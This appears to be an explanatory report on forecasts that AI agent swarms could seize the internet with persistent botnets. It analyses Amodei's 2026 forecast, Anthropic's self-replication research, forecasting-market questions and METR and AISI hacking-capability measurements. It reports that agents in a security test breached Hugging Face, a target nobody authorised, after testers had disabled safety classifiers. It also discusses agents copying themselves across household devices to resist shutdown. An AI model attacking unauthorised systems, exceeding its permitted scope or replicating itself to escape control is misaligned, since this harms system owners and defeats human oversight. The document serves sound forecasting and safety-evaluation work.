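# Short-range forecasts of AI agents acting on their own across the internet, and of the losses they could cause

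## What has been forecast, and the ideas needed to judge it

An AI agent is an AI model that has tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and takes many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. In 2025 and 2026, AI developers, security researchers and commentators published forecasts of what such agents would soon be able to do on the internet outside anyone's control, and the damage that could follow. They looked ahead by months, or by a year or two, so readers will find out fairly soon how accurate the forecasts were.

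One much-discussed forecast comes from *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay on why the industry should slow down, published on 12 September 2026 by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. He wrote that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", and added in parentheses that this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A swarm is many agents that run at once and exchange information. A botnet is a set of computers that someone controls remotely without their owners' consent.

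### The wording of the forecast

Amodei presented the forecast as a worry ("it's my worry that") about what a swarm "could be capable of". He did not predict that a swarm will take over the internet or, strictly, that one will be able to. He gave no probability, so a reader could fairly take him to mean 5 per cent or 60 per cent.

In July 2026, during a security test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei thought that a hypothetical swarm with greater capabilities and a similar level of misalignment could have done catastrophic damage, and his 6 to 12 months refer to the capabilities of that stronger swarm. Misalignment here means that a system pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend. Amodei expects capabilities to grow, but he assumes that misalignment stays about where it was in July. His statement could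 still be true if developers reduced misalignment, because it concerns what such a swarm could do, not whether anyone will be running one.

Amodei cites the accelerating rate of AI development as his reason. Earlier in the essay he writes that AI has advanced much faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. This is a reason to expect stronger agents in general, but it does not establish how strong agents would need to be for a takeover, or why the wait should be 6 to 12 months and not 3 or 30. He does not explain in the passage how he arrived at the window or the sum of money. Sabin (2026), in *The agents that could take over the internet — or not*, also remarked that Amodei had offered few specifics about how he expected the takeover to happen.

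Amodei's figure of "hundreds of billions" of dollars could mean anything from about 200 billion to just under a trillion, and he qualified it with "potentially." It estimates the damage if a takeover happens, and he did not reduce it to account for the chance that none does. He also expected the damage to keep increasing after that if AI grows more powerful without guardrails, but he gave no date or amount for the increase.

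The forecast window is easier to determine, because Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, reported the essay on the day it appeared. Six months from that day is 12 March 2027, and twelve months is 12 September 2027. In December 2026 the forecast is still open, since even the earlier date is about three months away.

Many readers will have seen the forecast secondhand, and some retellings changed it. Franzen's headline gives the full range of 6 to 12 months, but his opening paragraph gives only the early end, "within half a year". ETV Bharat's *Worries About An AI Internet Takeover Gain New Urgency Among Doomsday Scenarios* (2026) puts the damage at "billions of dollars", roughly a hundredth of Amodei's figure. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) omits the words about worry from the start of its quotation, which makes Amodei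 sound surer than he was.

### Botnets, open-weight models and misalignment

Criminals have run botnets for many years. *The rise of mega botnets weaponizing hacked devices for internet-scale attacks* (Jacobs, 2025) describes one that grew from 74,000 Android TV devices in 2023 to more than 10 million in 2025, and that Google told a US court it had dismantled. Its operators used it to produce fake clicks on advertisements, but Google noted that they could easily have used it for ransomware or to flood websites with traffic. Even 10 million hijacked devices did not amount to a takeover of the internet. The "entire internet" must therefore mean either far more machines or much more important ones, and Amodei did not say which.

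A botnet is a network of hijacked computers, whether a person or an AI controls it. ETV Bharat confuses the machines with the agents when it describes a botnet as a network of AI bots linked by malware. Agents could build a botnet and direct it from a data centre, much as a human criminal directs one from a laptop, in which case whoever runs the data centre could switch the agents off. The AI models could also run on the hijacked computers, in which case no outside operator could switch them off. Amodei's phrase fits both arrangements, but they differ in how much computing power the agents need and how defenders could stop them.

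Much depends on who holds the model's parameters (also called weights), the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. An open-weight model's developer has published its parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run it outside the developer's control. Users of a closed model send their requests to a service run by the developer or a partner, who can watch for abuse and cut people off. Sabin reported that Anthropic had seen malicious users move to open models after running into the safeguards on its own model, Claude. An agent that copied itself from machine to machine would need access to its own parameters, which it could download from a public site if it ran on an open-weight model.

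An AI agent can be misaligned without having plans of its own. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale describes "misaligned behavior" that includes actions counter to what the user wanted, such as gaining access to other organisations' systems. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University quoted by ETV Bharat, argues that the agents in the summer's incidents did exactly what their training had taught them. He may well be right, but their behaviour would still be misaligned if the training rewarded methods that its designers did not want.

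Misuse differs from misalignment in that a person wants the attack and uses the agent as a tool. Amodei's forecast is about misalignment, but much of the evidence people cite in discussing it concerns misuse, including the state-backed and criminal hackers in Sabin's report who automate their attacks with swarms. Those cases are good evidence of what agents can do, but weak evidence of whether agents would do it unasked.

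### Capability forecasts and event forecasts

Suppose a driving instructor says in January that a pupil will be able to drive from London to Edinburgh by June. This is a capability forecast, meaning a forecast that someone or something will be able to do a thing by a certain date, whether or not they do it. A long supervised drive on other roads would nearly settle whether the instructor was right, even if the pupil never went to Edinburgh. If the instructor says instead that the pupil will drive to Edinburgh by June, that is an event forecast, and it is correct only if the pupil makes the journey by then. Because the journey requires the skill, the event can never be more probable than the capability for the same deadline. It is usually much less probable, because the journey also requires a car, a free weekend and a reason to go.

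Amodei forecast what a swarm of AI agents could do, but the cost he attached to the forecast is that of an actual event. A swarm that could take over the internet but did not would cost far less than hundreds of billions of dollars. For losses on that scale, someone must also be running such a swarm, it must make the attempt, and defenders must fail to stop it in time. A takeover before 12 September 2027 would prove the capability, but if none happens by then, Amodei may still have been right about what agents could do.

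### What Amodei and Anthropic said before and after

The September forecast was more definite than what Amodei had written earlier in the year. Fortune (2026) reported that in January he argued "powerful AI" could arrive as soon as the next one to two years. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei defined this as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and able to use everything a remote worker can use, which includes taking actions on the internet. "As soon as" sets no latest date, so no outcome within the two years could have counted against him. In June he wrote that serious risks from AI autonomy "may not be far behind" those in cybersecurity and biology, but he was no more specific than that. The September forecast, made after the attack on Hugging Face, specified a particular harm, a period with an end date, and an amount of money.

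Anthropic returned to the subject on 12 October with a post on its site, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026). Zhou and Freeman forecast that small AI models, meaning those with up to 30 billion parameters, may be months away from copying themselves across cheap internet-connected devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. They reported that these models can already complete many of the separate steps but make mistakes when combining them. A stronger model, GLM-5.2, completed the whole sequence in a simplified test. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, and thought that small self-replicating models might be possible soon after.

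Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic warns of AI models spreading across internet* (2026) presents Zhou and Freeman's post as adding detail to Amodei's warning, and The Indian Express' *AI could 'self-replicate' and hijack internet, warns Anthropic* (2026) treats it as an endorsement of his views. Both descriptions are partly fair. Zhou and Freeman proposed a way in which a botnet could become persistent, since a program that runs on thousands of household devices has no central point to shut off. They also said openly that their forecast depends on the historical rate of improvement continuing, a condition Amodei had not stated. But they studied small models on weak devices, which is far short of the entire internet, and they warned that such a replicator might be slow, taking days to double its numbers. The company's announcement on X, as reported by The Indian Express, was more dramatic and described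 a rogue swarm that would spread quickly and break into data centres. Zhou and Freeman connect the two by treating slow replicators as an early sign of faster ones. They also predict a future "awash with agents", some of them beyond human control, but say that this prediction goes beyond their experiments.

Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told reporters that nobody yet knows how likely models are to spread on their own. "It's not zero, but nor is it guaranteed," she said. The October post described the mechanism more concretely but did not estimate that likelihood.

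Two weeks later Anthropic filed its share prospectus. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes a warning that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". The warning is general and gives no date. After a close reading of the filing, the commentator thezvi judged in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". That may be true, but prospectuses list whatever could hurt shareholders and seldom say when it might happen, so the general wording is poor evidence that Amodei has changed his mind. IBTimes UK was still reporting his original forecast in November 2026, when outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator revived interest in it. Investigations of those outages pointed to technical faults and found no evidence of malicious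 AI.

### Other forecasts of the same kind

*Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, an article on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, Schneier on Security, opens with an openly fictional scenario set in July 2028. A chain reaction among the agents that run cloud services, power grids and share trading causes hundreds of deaths and wipes trillions of dollars off stock markets, even though each agent does what its owner wants. Unlike Amodei's scenario, this one requires neither misalignment in any single agent nor an attack.

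OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra, a model then in preparation. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches this threshold if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world critical systems. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when a person supplies only the overall goal. This definition is the most exact account of a capability in any of these statements, but the notice concerns what a model could do in August 2026 and gives no date for any further advance.

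Rahul Madduluri, co-founder of the security company Doppel, told Sabin in September that persistent swarms could already cause "many billions in damage". His forecast is for an earlier date than Amodei's and a much smaller scale.

| Who | When | What agents could do | Window | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schneier on Security | November 2025 | Set off a cascade of failures across networked systems (fiction) | July 2028 | None | Hundreds of deaths; trillions of dollars off stock markets |
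| Amodei | January 2026 | Do anything a remote worker can do online, at above Nobel level | One to two years at the soonest | None | None |
| OpenAI | 7 August 2026 | Attack well-defended systems without human help | Already possible, "cannot rule out" | None | None |
| Amodei | 12 September 2026 | Take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet | 12 March to 12 September 2027 | None | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
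| Madduluri, in Sabin | 15 September 2026 | Cause damage as persistent swarms | Already possible | None | Many billions of dollars |
| Zhou and Freeman | 12 October 2026 | Copy themselves across cheap household devices, using small models | Required skill by end of 2026; replicators perhaps soon after | None | None |

No entry in the table has a probability. The losses range from billions to trillions, and the largest is a fall in share prices, which is not the same as a cost to the economy.

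Some of the security specialists Sabin quotes think that swarms could do serious damage, though none of them endorses the forecast of a takeover of the entire internet. Others call such a takeover nearly impossible, or find the idea of a malicious swarm far-fetched. Their disagreement involves several separate questions, including how capable agents are now, how fast they will improve, whether they could spread on the live internet, and what that would cost. The following sections take these questions in order.

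## Wording the forecast so that it can be settled

On 12 September 2027 there will be no agreed way to tell whether Amodei was right, because he never said what would count as taking over the internet. Numa Dhamani, head of machine learning at the security company iVerify, raised this problem within days of the essay. "The more useful question is what 'take over' means operationally," Dhamani told Sabin, pointing out that the internet runs across many separate networks and technologies. Readers would disagree about whether it was a takeover if agents controlled half the world's home routers, or three large cloud companies.

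Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, complained instead that anyone can come up with "an endless amount of science-fiction plots" if they don't have to show their premises or how they get from the concept to reality. Better wording does not resolve this complaint, since a precise forecast can still be unsupported, but it does make gaps in the reasoning easier to see. If a question requires agents to hold machines for 30 days, a forecaster who answers yes has to explain how the agents would last that long while people tried to remove them.

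Two other specialists thought that agents could do great harm without a complete takeover. Madduluri, of Doppel, argued that they would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global impact. Jack Nelson, security chief at the software company Ivanti, said that thousands of agents making "good enough" decisions at machine speed could cause meaningful disruption. Neither contradicts Dhamani, because both describe a smaller event than the one Amodei named. A takeover could also happen without very large losses, as criminals have run enormous botnets mainly to fake clicks on advertisements. The takeover and the damage therefore need separate questions.

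### A ladder of events

The table below lists five events that a question could ask about, from the weakest to the strongest.

| | Event | Had AI agents done it by early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complete an attack in a test | Yes |
| 2 | Breach one live organisation without instruction | Yes, on most readings of "without instruction" |
| 3 | Keep a lasting presence on a stated number of machines | No publicly confirmed case on a large scale |
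| 4 | Disrupt a supplier on which thousands of firms depend | No publicly confirmed case, though ordinary faults do it |
| 5 | Control a large share of all connected devices | No, and neither has anyone else |

GLM-5.2's run in Zhou and Freeman's simplified test is one example of a completed attack. The obvious example of a breach of a live organisation is Hugging Face, where, according to IBTimes UK, the agents ran their own code on dozens of servers and gained full control of one. These agents were taking part in a hacking test, and the testers had turned off the safety classifiers, which are filters that normally block dangerous work. The agents had been told to hack something, but not Hugging Face, so people could argue about whether they acted "without instruction". Wording the forecast as "against a target that no person had authorised" avoids that argument.

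Whether agents count as having a lasting presence depends almost entirely on how many servers the forecast question requires. Dozens of servers would meet a threshold of ten but not a thousand. Human criminals passed far higher thresholds years ago, so the question must also require that agents run the operation themselves.

Madduluri's scenario is the disruption of a major supplier. This is fairly easy to recognise, because thousands of customers complain at once, but it is hard to prove that agents caused it. With control of a large share of devices, the problem is deciding what to count. A smart oven and a data-centre server are one device each, yet an attacker can do far more with the server.

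A person can say without contradiction that agents have already attacked the internet, might soon bring down an important part of it, and will almost certainly not take it over.

### Ability, opportunity, inclination and consequence

People with the same event in mind may still be asking different questions about it. They may want to know whether agents have the ability to do it, whether agents with that ability will get the opportunity (the access, computing power and time), or whether agents would be inclined to try it unasked. Or they may care mostly about the consequence, meaning the damage that follows.

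In the Hugging Face attack, the agents clearly had the ability to break in. Their opportunity came partly from the testers, who had removed a safeguard, and partly from weaknesses in the systems meant to isolate them. They showed an inclination to go after a target nobody had given them. The consequence was small. OpenAI said that the attack did not affect customer data or the availability of the service. A forecast of "a serious incident" could therefore have been judged right on ability, opportunity and inclination, but wrong on consequence.

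Amodei forecast the ability, assumed the inclination, put a figure on the consequence and left out opportunity. Other questions focus on inclination. Manifold's *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down*, adapted from a study of expert forecasts, asks whether developers will try to disable an expensive AI system after it has shown "power-seeking" behaviour, such as taking control of a bank account. The answer could be yes even if the system caused no financial loss.

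Confusing technical capability with deployment or with effects on society can change a forecast a lot. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report largely drafted by language models and checked by people, separates the three. It cites a survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. Their median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to deploy the machines, was 2116. Different ways of framing the same definition shifted estimates by 10 to 15 years. Shifts that large shouldn't be expected in a forecast about next year, but a much smaller one can turn a yes into a no when the forecast covers only six months. Sarma and colleagues also found that people who share definitions and data still disagree widely, so good wording will remove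 only part of the dispute.

### Deciding what caused an outage

A question about an event needs a rule for deciding who or what was responsible for it. The outages of November 2026 are a useful test of any such rule. Microsoft's email and office services failed around the world in the second week of the month. On Friday 13 November the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, stopped flights nationwide for more than four hours. The following Monday, a fault at JPMorgan Chase delayed customers' payments.

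That Monday Markwayne Mullin, the US Homeland Security Secretary, told Fox News that an unnamed man in the tech industry blamed "SI", short for superintelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. Mullin added that this "kind of makes sense to me". The longer quotation in Tangermann (2026), *Homeland Security Head Says Huge Outages Are Linked to AI*, shows that the man was talking about AI tools that write and repair code, whose changes then ripple through old systems. Mullin was therefore not confirming Amodei's fears, though the shorter quotation sounds as if he was. He also said he was 98 per cent certain that the country was not seeing a cyberattack, and according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon Drops New Chaos Theory After Speaking to ‘One Guy’* he called the incidents "all individually unrelated".

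None of the explanations given for these outages involves an attack by AI agents. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix and said that AI and agents were not the source, while JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, according to Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026). The FAA's explanation did not come until 1 December, 18 days after the ground stop, when its head, Bryan Bedford, told Congress that a technician in Arkansas had forced through the installation of a router on a faulty fibre-optic line. This set off a flood of messages that overwhelmed the network, according to MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026). The contractor, L3Harris, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. WSB Radio's *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* notes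 that the analysis is preliminary, and Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* reports that the transportation secretary asked for an independent investigation the day after Bedford spoke.

Suspicion was understandable in the first few days. The FAA had launched an AI tool called SMART nationwide three days before the ground stop, though officials denied that it played any part. In the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026), Marcus Rogers, a cyber forensics specialist at Purdue, asked how companies that did not yet know the cause could know it was not a cyberattack. Herbert Lin of Stanford thought it very unlikely that a single agent was behind all the failures, but did not rule it out. Both positions were reasonable on 18 November, but anyone settling a question that week would have had much less evidence than two weeks later, which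 is a good reason to leave time for investigation after a deadline.

AI may still have contributed indirectly to some of the trouble. Senator Mark Warner argued that AI now finds security flaws so quickly that organisations rush out repairs, which strain systems not built for that pace. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed an outage at the National Security Agency on repairs to PHP, a programming language in which AI had helped to find flaws. If he is right, AI contributed to an outage without any agent attacking anything. If the forecast question is only whether "AI caused" a disruption, both yes and no would be defensible answers in this case.

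### Questions that forecasting platforms have asked

Several forecasting platforms have asked about damage from AI. The question closest to Amodei's is *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* on Manifold, a market where people bet play money. It asks whether an AI system will escape its developers' control in 2026 and directly cause more than $100 million in damage. It excludes human misuse, as a question about misalignment should, but it also resolves as No if the system "was operating as designed". Misra argues that the agents in the summer's incidents did exactly what their training had taught them. A trader who agreed with him could argue that even a very costly rogue attack did not count.

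Manifold's *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026?* uses the legal standard of proof "preponderance of the evidence", which means more likely than not. But it covers only agents that a company's own staff switched on, so an attack by one company's agents on another would not qualify.

Two broader questions have higher probabilities for larger losses. Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* counts each death as $10 million, so 100 deaths would meet the threshold. Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* has similar thresholds. Both questions would also count accidents that have nothing to do with hacking, so we can infer little about swarms from their probabilities.

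dschwarz and will_aldred (2023), in *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country*, asked Metaculus members whether such a disaster would be "widely attributed" to an AI cyberattack before 2025. November's outages show the weakness of that phrase, because many people can blame AI on Monday and accept a faulty router by December.

The most careful wording comes from RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025). It names the 19 countries that count and gives examples of sufficient disruption, such as an outage of two hours or a loss of more than $1 million. A government, major security firm or similar body must attribute the attack to a state in a formal assessment, with reasonable confidence. The wording is weakest on the role of AI, since an attack with AI-written phishing emails could qualify,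 and a credible report that called the attack "AI-powered" would be enough to meet the AI requirement.

| Platform | Event | Deadline | Probability | Date of reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold | Uncontrolled AI causes over $100 million in damage | End of 2026 | 25% | 9 May 2026 |
| Manifold | Company worth over $10 billion seriously damaged by its own agent | End of 2026 | 21% | 19 April 2026 |
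| Manifold | AI incident costs $1 billion or 100 lives | End of 2026 / end of 2027 | 25% / 45% | 30 October 2025 |
| Metaculus | AI malfunction costs $1 billion or 100 lives | Before 2032 | 75% | January 2025 |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | State-linked AI-enabled attack disrupts infrastructure in a G20 country | Before 1 July 2026 | 4%, resolved No | At closing |
| dschwarz and will_aldred, on Metaculus | Infrastructure disaster over $1 billion blamed on an AI cyberattack | Before 2025 | 1%, resolved No | At closing |

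All of these figures predate the attack on Hugging Face, so they don't account for it. Some come from very few people. The $100 million question had 26 traders, and the question about company agents had only seven. The 4 per cent forecast for the state-linked attack was the last one before the question closed, when almost no time remained for an attack to happen. Polymarket, where people bet real money, seems to have had no comparable market, though the search was limited and could easily have missed one.

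The probabilities also depend on how strictly the question is worded. On a loosely worded Manifold question about an "AI safety incident", one trader offered to bet the probability down to 20 per cent if the criteria were stricter. According to another comment in the thread, a Tesla driving itself into a truck could already count as such an incident.

### Amodei's forecast as two questions

Amodei's forecast can be turned into one question about capability and one about an event. The capability question uses a cyber range, a simulated computer network for testing attacks safely.

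| | Capability question | Event question |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Can a swarm of AI agents take over most of a large simulated network and keep it? | Will AI agents build and hold a very large botnet that no person asked for? |
| Threshold | At least half of 10,000 varied machines, held for 14 days against human defenders, with people supplying only the overall goal | At least 100 million devices, held at the same time for 30 days, with no person directing the agents' steps |
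| Deadline | Test completed by 12 September 2027 | The 30 days completed by 12 September 2027 |
| Source | Report by a government AI security institute or an independent evaluator, published by 12 March 2028 | Formal finding by a national cybersecurity agency, or by two major security firms working separately, published by 12 March 2028 |
| Doubtful cases | Void if nobody runs a suitable test. A Yes to the event question also counts as a Yes here. | If estimates of size differ, the lowest counts. Politicians' remarks do not count. Void if investigators confirm the botnet but cannot tell whether a person ordered it. |

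The numbers are matters of judgement, and anyone can choose others before the results come in. A hundred million devices is about ten times the size of the botnet that Google dismantled, but far less than the entire internet. The threshold is deliberately low so that a No would rule out a takeover of the entire internet. A Yes would be alarming, but it would not prove Amodei's full claim.

The capability question is a weaker test of what Amodei wrote. Ten thousand simulated machines are much simpler than the internet, so a swarm that succeeded against them might fail on the real one. If the evaluators had no access to the strongest models, a failed test would not refute him. Voiding the question when nobody runs the test at least stops sceptics from winning by default. Forecasters could also answer both questions for 12 March 2027, the early end of his window, to show how much of their probability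 falls in the first six months.

Neither question covers the scenario that worries Madduluri. Agents could do enormous damage by shutting down three major software suppliers from a few hundred machines, and the event question would still resolve as No. A question meant to cover that scenario would have to ask about the suppliers directly or set a threshold for damage in dollars.

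## Measuring what agents can do today

The capability question above is whether a swarm could seize half of 10,000 simulated machines and hold them for two weeks against human defenders. The published tests are much smaller. Most give one agent one self-contained task at a time, and the testers summarise its results as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that a model completes at a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025), from the research non-profit METR, introduced this measure. Others have since applied it to hacking.

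### How to calculate a time horizon

METR first times people on the tasks it gives to AI agents. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people are professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. In their reanalysis of METR's data, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) count 228 tasks, with about four human attempts at each. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. METR used an expert's figure for the 29 per cent of tasks that had no usable timings.

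The model then attempts the same tasks. METR connects it to a scaffold, which is software that passes the model's commands to its tools and returns the results. The model gets six runs at each task, up to a limit on time and on tokens, the fragments of words in which it reads and writes. METR then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task:

log(p/(1−p)) = α − β·log₂(t)

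Here p is the probability that the model completes a task, t is the number of minutes the task takes a human, and "log" is the natural logarithm. The odds of success are p/(1−p). For a given β, a larger α means a more capable model. A larger β means that the odds of success fall more steeply as tasks get longer, since doubling a task's length lowers the right-hand side by β.

Suppose a model has α = 4.8 and β = 0.6 (both numbers are invented). At a 50 per cent chance of success, the odds are 1 and their natural logarithm is 0, so log₂(t) = 4.8/0.6 = 8. The 50 per cent horizon is therefore 2⁸ = 256 minutes, a little over four hours. At 80 per cent, the odds are 4 and their natural logarithm is about 1.386, so log₂(t) = (4.8 − 1.386)/0.6 ≈ 5.69. The 80 per cent horizon is therefore about 52 minutes.

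| Human time for the task | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 97% |
| 16 minutes | 92% |
| 52 minutes | 80% |
| 256 minutes | 50% |
| 1,024 minutes (about 17 hours) | 23% |

Real models show similar gaps between the two horizons. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied the method to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. The best model, GPT-5.4, had a 50 per cent horizon of 4.28 hours, while the 80 per cent horizons were 1 to 1.35 hours.

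The hours in a four-hour horizon measure how long a task takes a person, not how long an agent can work before it breaks down. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. The horizon also doesn't depend on how often an agent repeats a task. METR, for example, treats solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many workers could share the problems. Breaking into a thousand similar home routers may be much the same, in which case a swarm of agents with a modest horizon could still do it. Keeping control of those routers while people try to take them back looks more like one long task, because each step depends on what happened before.

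The result also depends on whom the testers time. METR thinks its timings are probably too long, because the people it hires know less about a task than people who do similar work every day. For a hacking contest, *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) calculated the horizon several times, counting a different share of the human teams as experts each time, and the estimates changed. If only the fastest teams count, the measured length of every task falls, so the same AI performance gives a shorter horizon.

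### Reliability over a long operation

An agent that must complete ten tasks in a row without retries will finish about once in a thousand attempts if it succeeds at each task half the time. At 80 per cent per task it will finish about 11 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent about 90 per cent. The 80 per cent horizon therefore matters more than the 50 per cent horizon for long, unsupervised operations, and even 80 per cent is not very reliable. On the invented curve above, the 99 per cent horizon would be little more than a minute. METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring one accurately would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

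Retrying a task greatly improves the odds of success if a failed attempt has no consequences. Seven independent attempts at a task with a 50 per cent success rate would produce at least one success more than 99 per cent of the time, and a swarm can make seven attempts at once. But attempts by the same model are far from independent, so a thousand copies of it could all get stuck at the same point. METR found that GPT-5, whose 50 per cent horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, and failed every time on another third. Across all the models in METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's repeated runs at a task all had the same outcome in 83 per cent of cases, compared with about 60 per cent if the runs had been independent.

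A swarm of different models might do better. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a case in which one model used the progress a different model had already made against a target, which saved time and money. One case is not enough to estimate how much a mixed swarm would gain.

### The AI Security Institute's hacking tasks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, calculates time horizons only for hacking tasks. In each task, the model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained target system. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, says the institute timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It focuses on the 80 per cent horizon, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model.

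Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to about 50 companies in April 2026, did so well on AISI's tasks that the institute could not properly measure its time horizon. Only six of the tasks take a human expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt. When a model hardly ever fails at the longest tasks, testers cannot tell where its success rate would start to drop, so its horizon could be slightly or many times longer than the longest task. AISI also has only a few human timings for those six tasks.

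The two models achieved this on a small budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, which AISI uses so that it can compare new models with old ones. AISI says this limit understates what the new models can do. GPT-5.5 solved its remaining long task on every attempt once AISI lifted the limit. Without a limit, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a horizon.

These results do not show that Mythos Preview could solve every hacking problem AISI had. AISI reported in April that an earlier version of the model succeeded 73 per cent of the time on its expert-level challenges, even with a limit of 50 million tokens. No model had completed any challenge at that level before April 2025. Part of the explanation for the failures may be that long tasks and hard tasks are different things. AI models fail at some tasks that people finish quickly, and they easily complete others that people find hard.

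### Attacks on whole simulated networks

A botnet operator has to combine many skills, and short tasks do not test that. AISI therefore built two cyber ranges. "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. "Cooling Tower" simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

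| Model | "The Last Ones" | "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 attempts | Not solved |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5, first report | 2 of 10 attempts | Not solved |
| GPT-5.5, later report | 3 of 10 attempts | Not solved |

The first GPT-5.5 result comes from Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), and the later one from AISI's May post. Ten attempts are too few to rank the models with confidence. A 95 per cent confidence interval for a model's true success rate is about 26 to 88 per cent if it finishes in 6 of 10 attempts, and about 7 to 65 per cent if it finishes in 3. These ranges overlap heavily, and GPT-5.5's rise from 2 to 3 could easily be chance.

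Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined scores from about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index, and Mythos Preview was clearly ahead of GPT-5.5 on that index too. This is stronger evidence that Mythos Preview is better at hacking. A forecaster doesn't need to know which model is better, only that no model had ever finished "The Last Ones" in February 2026 and that models from two companies had by May.

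Extra computing power accounts for part of the success. When AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 per cent, and the gains had not levelled off. The person running the agent needed no special skill to get these gains. Newer models also got further on the same budget. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps in "The Last Ones", and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. The best single run by any of the seven models reached step 22.

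Cost is unlikely to deter anyone from trying repeatedly. In hacking tests with a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 for an average run and less than $60 for the most expensive one. The ranges allow up to twice as many tokens, so runs on them may cost more, but probably not enough to matter to a criminal group or a government.

The conditions on both ranges favoured the attacker. The networks were small, nobody was defending them, and AISI gave each agent a foothold inside before it started. An agent that breaks into a real company usually has to get in by itself and avoid setting off alarms. The agents in these tests also did not have to keep control of the machines they took over. Finishing "The Last Ones" shows that an agent can take over a small network, but Amodei's "persistent botnet" would require agents to hold a vast number of machines after their owners had noticed.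 RAND recommends that tests include active defenders, because models may soon be able to finish nearly all the exercises that lack them. AISI is already adding defences to its ranges.

### How much the setup changes the score

In 2026, Lyptus Research, an AI safety research organisation, calculated 50 per cent horizons for hacking. It tested models on a collection of hacking benchmarks and had ten professional hackers calibrate the time estimates for 291 tasks. Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the main result in his newsletter, *Import AI 452*. GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded half the time on tasks that take experts 3.1 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so on tasks that take them 3.2 hours.

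Those figures apply to a budget of two million tokens. When Lyptus gave GPT-5.3 Codex ten million tokens on the same tasks, the model's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Comparing published horizons therefore requires checking the token budgets, because a larger budget may make a model look more capable.

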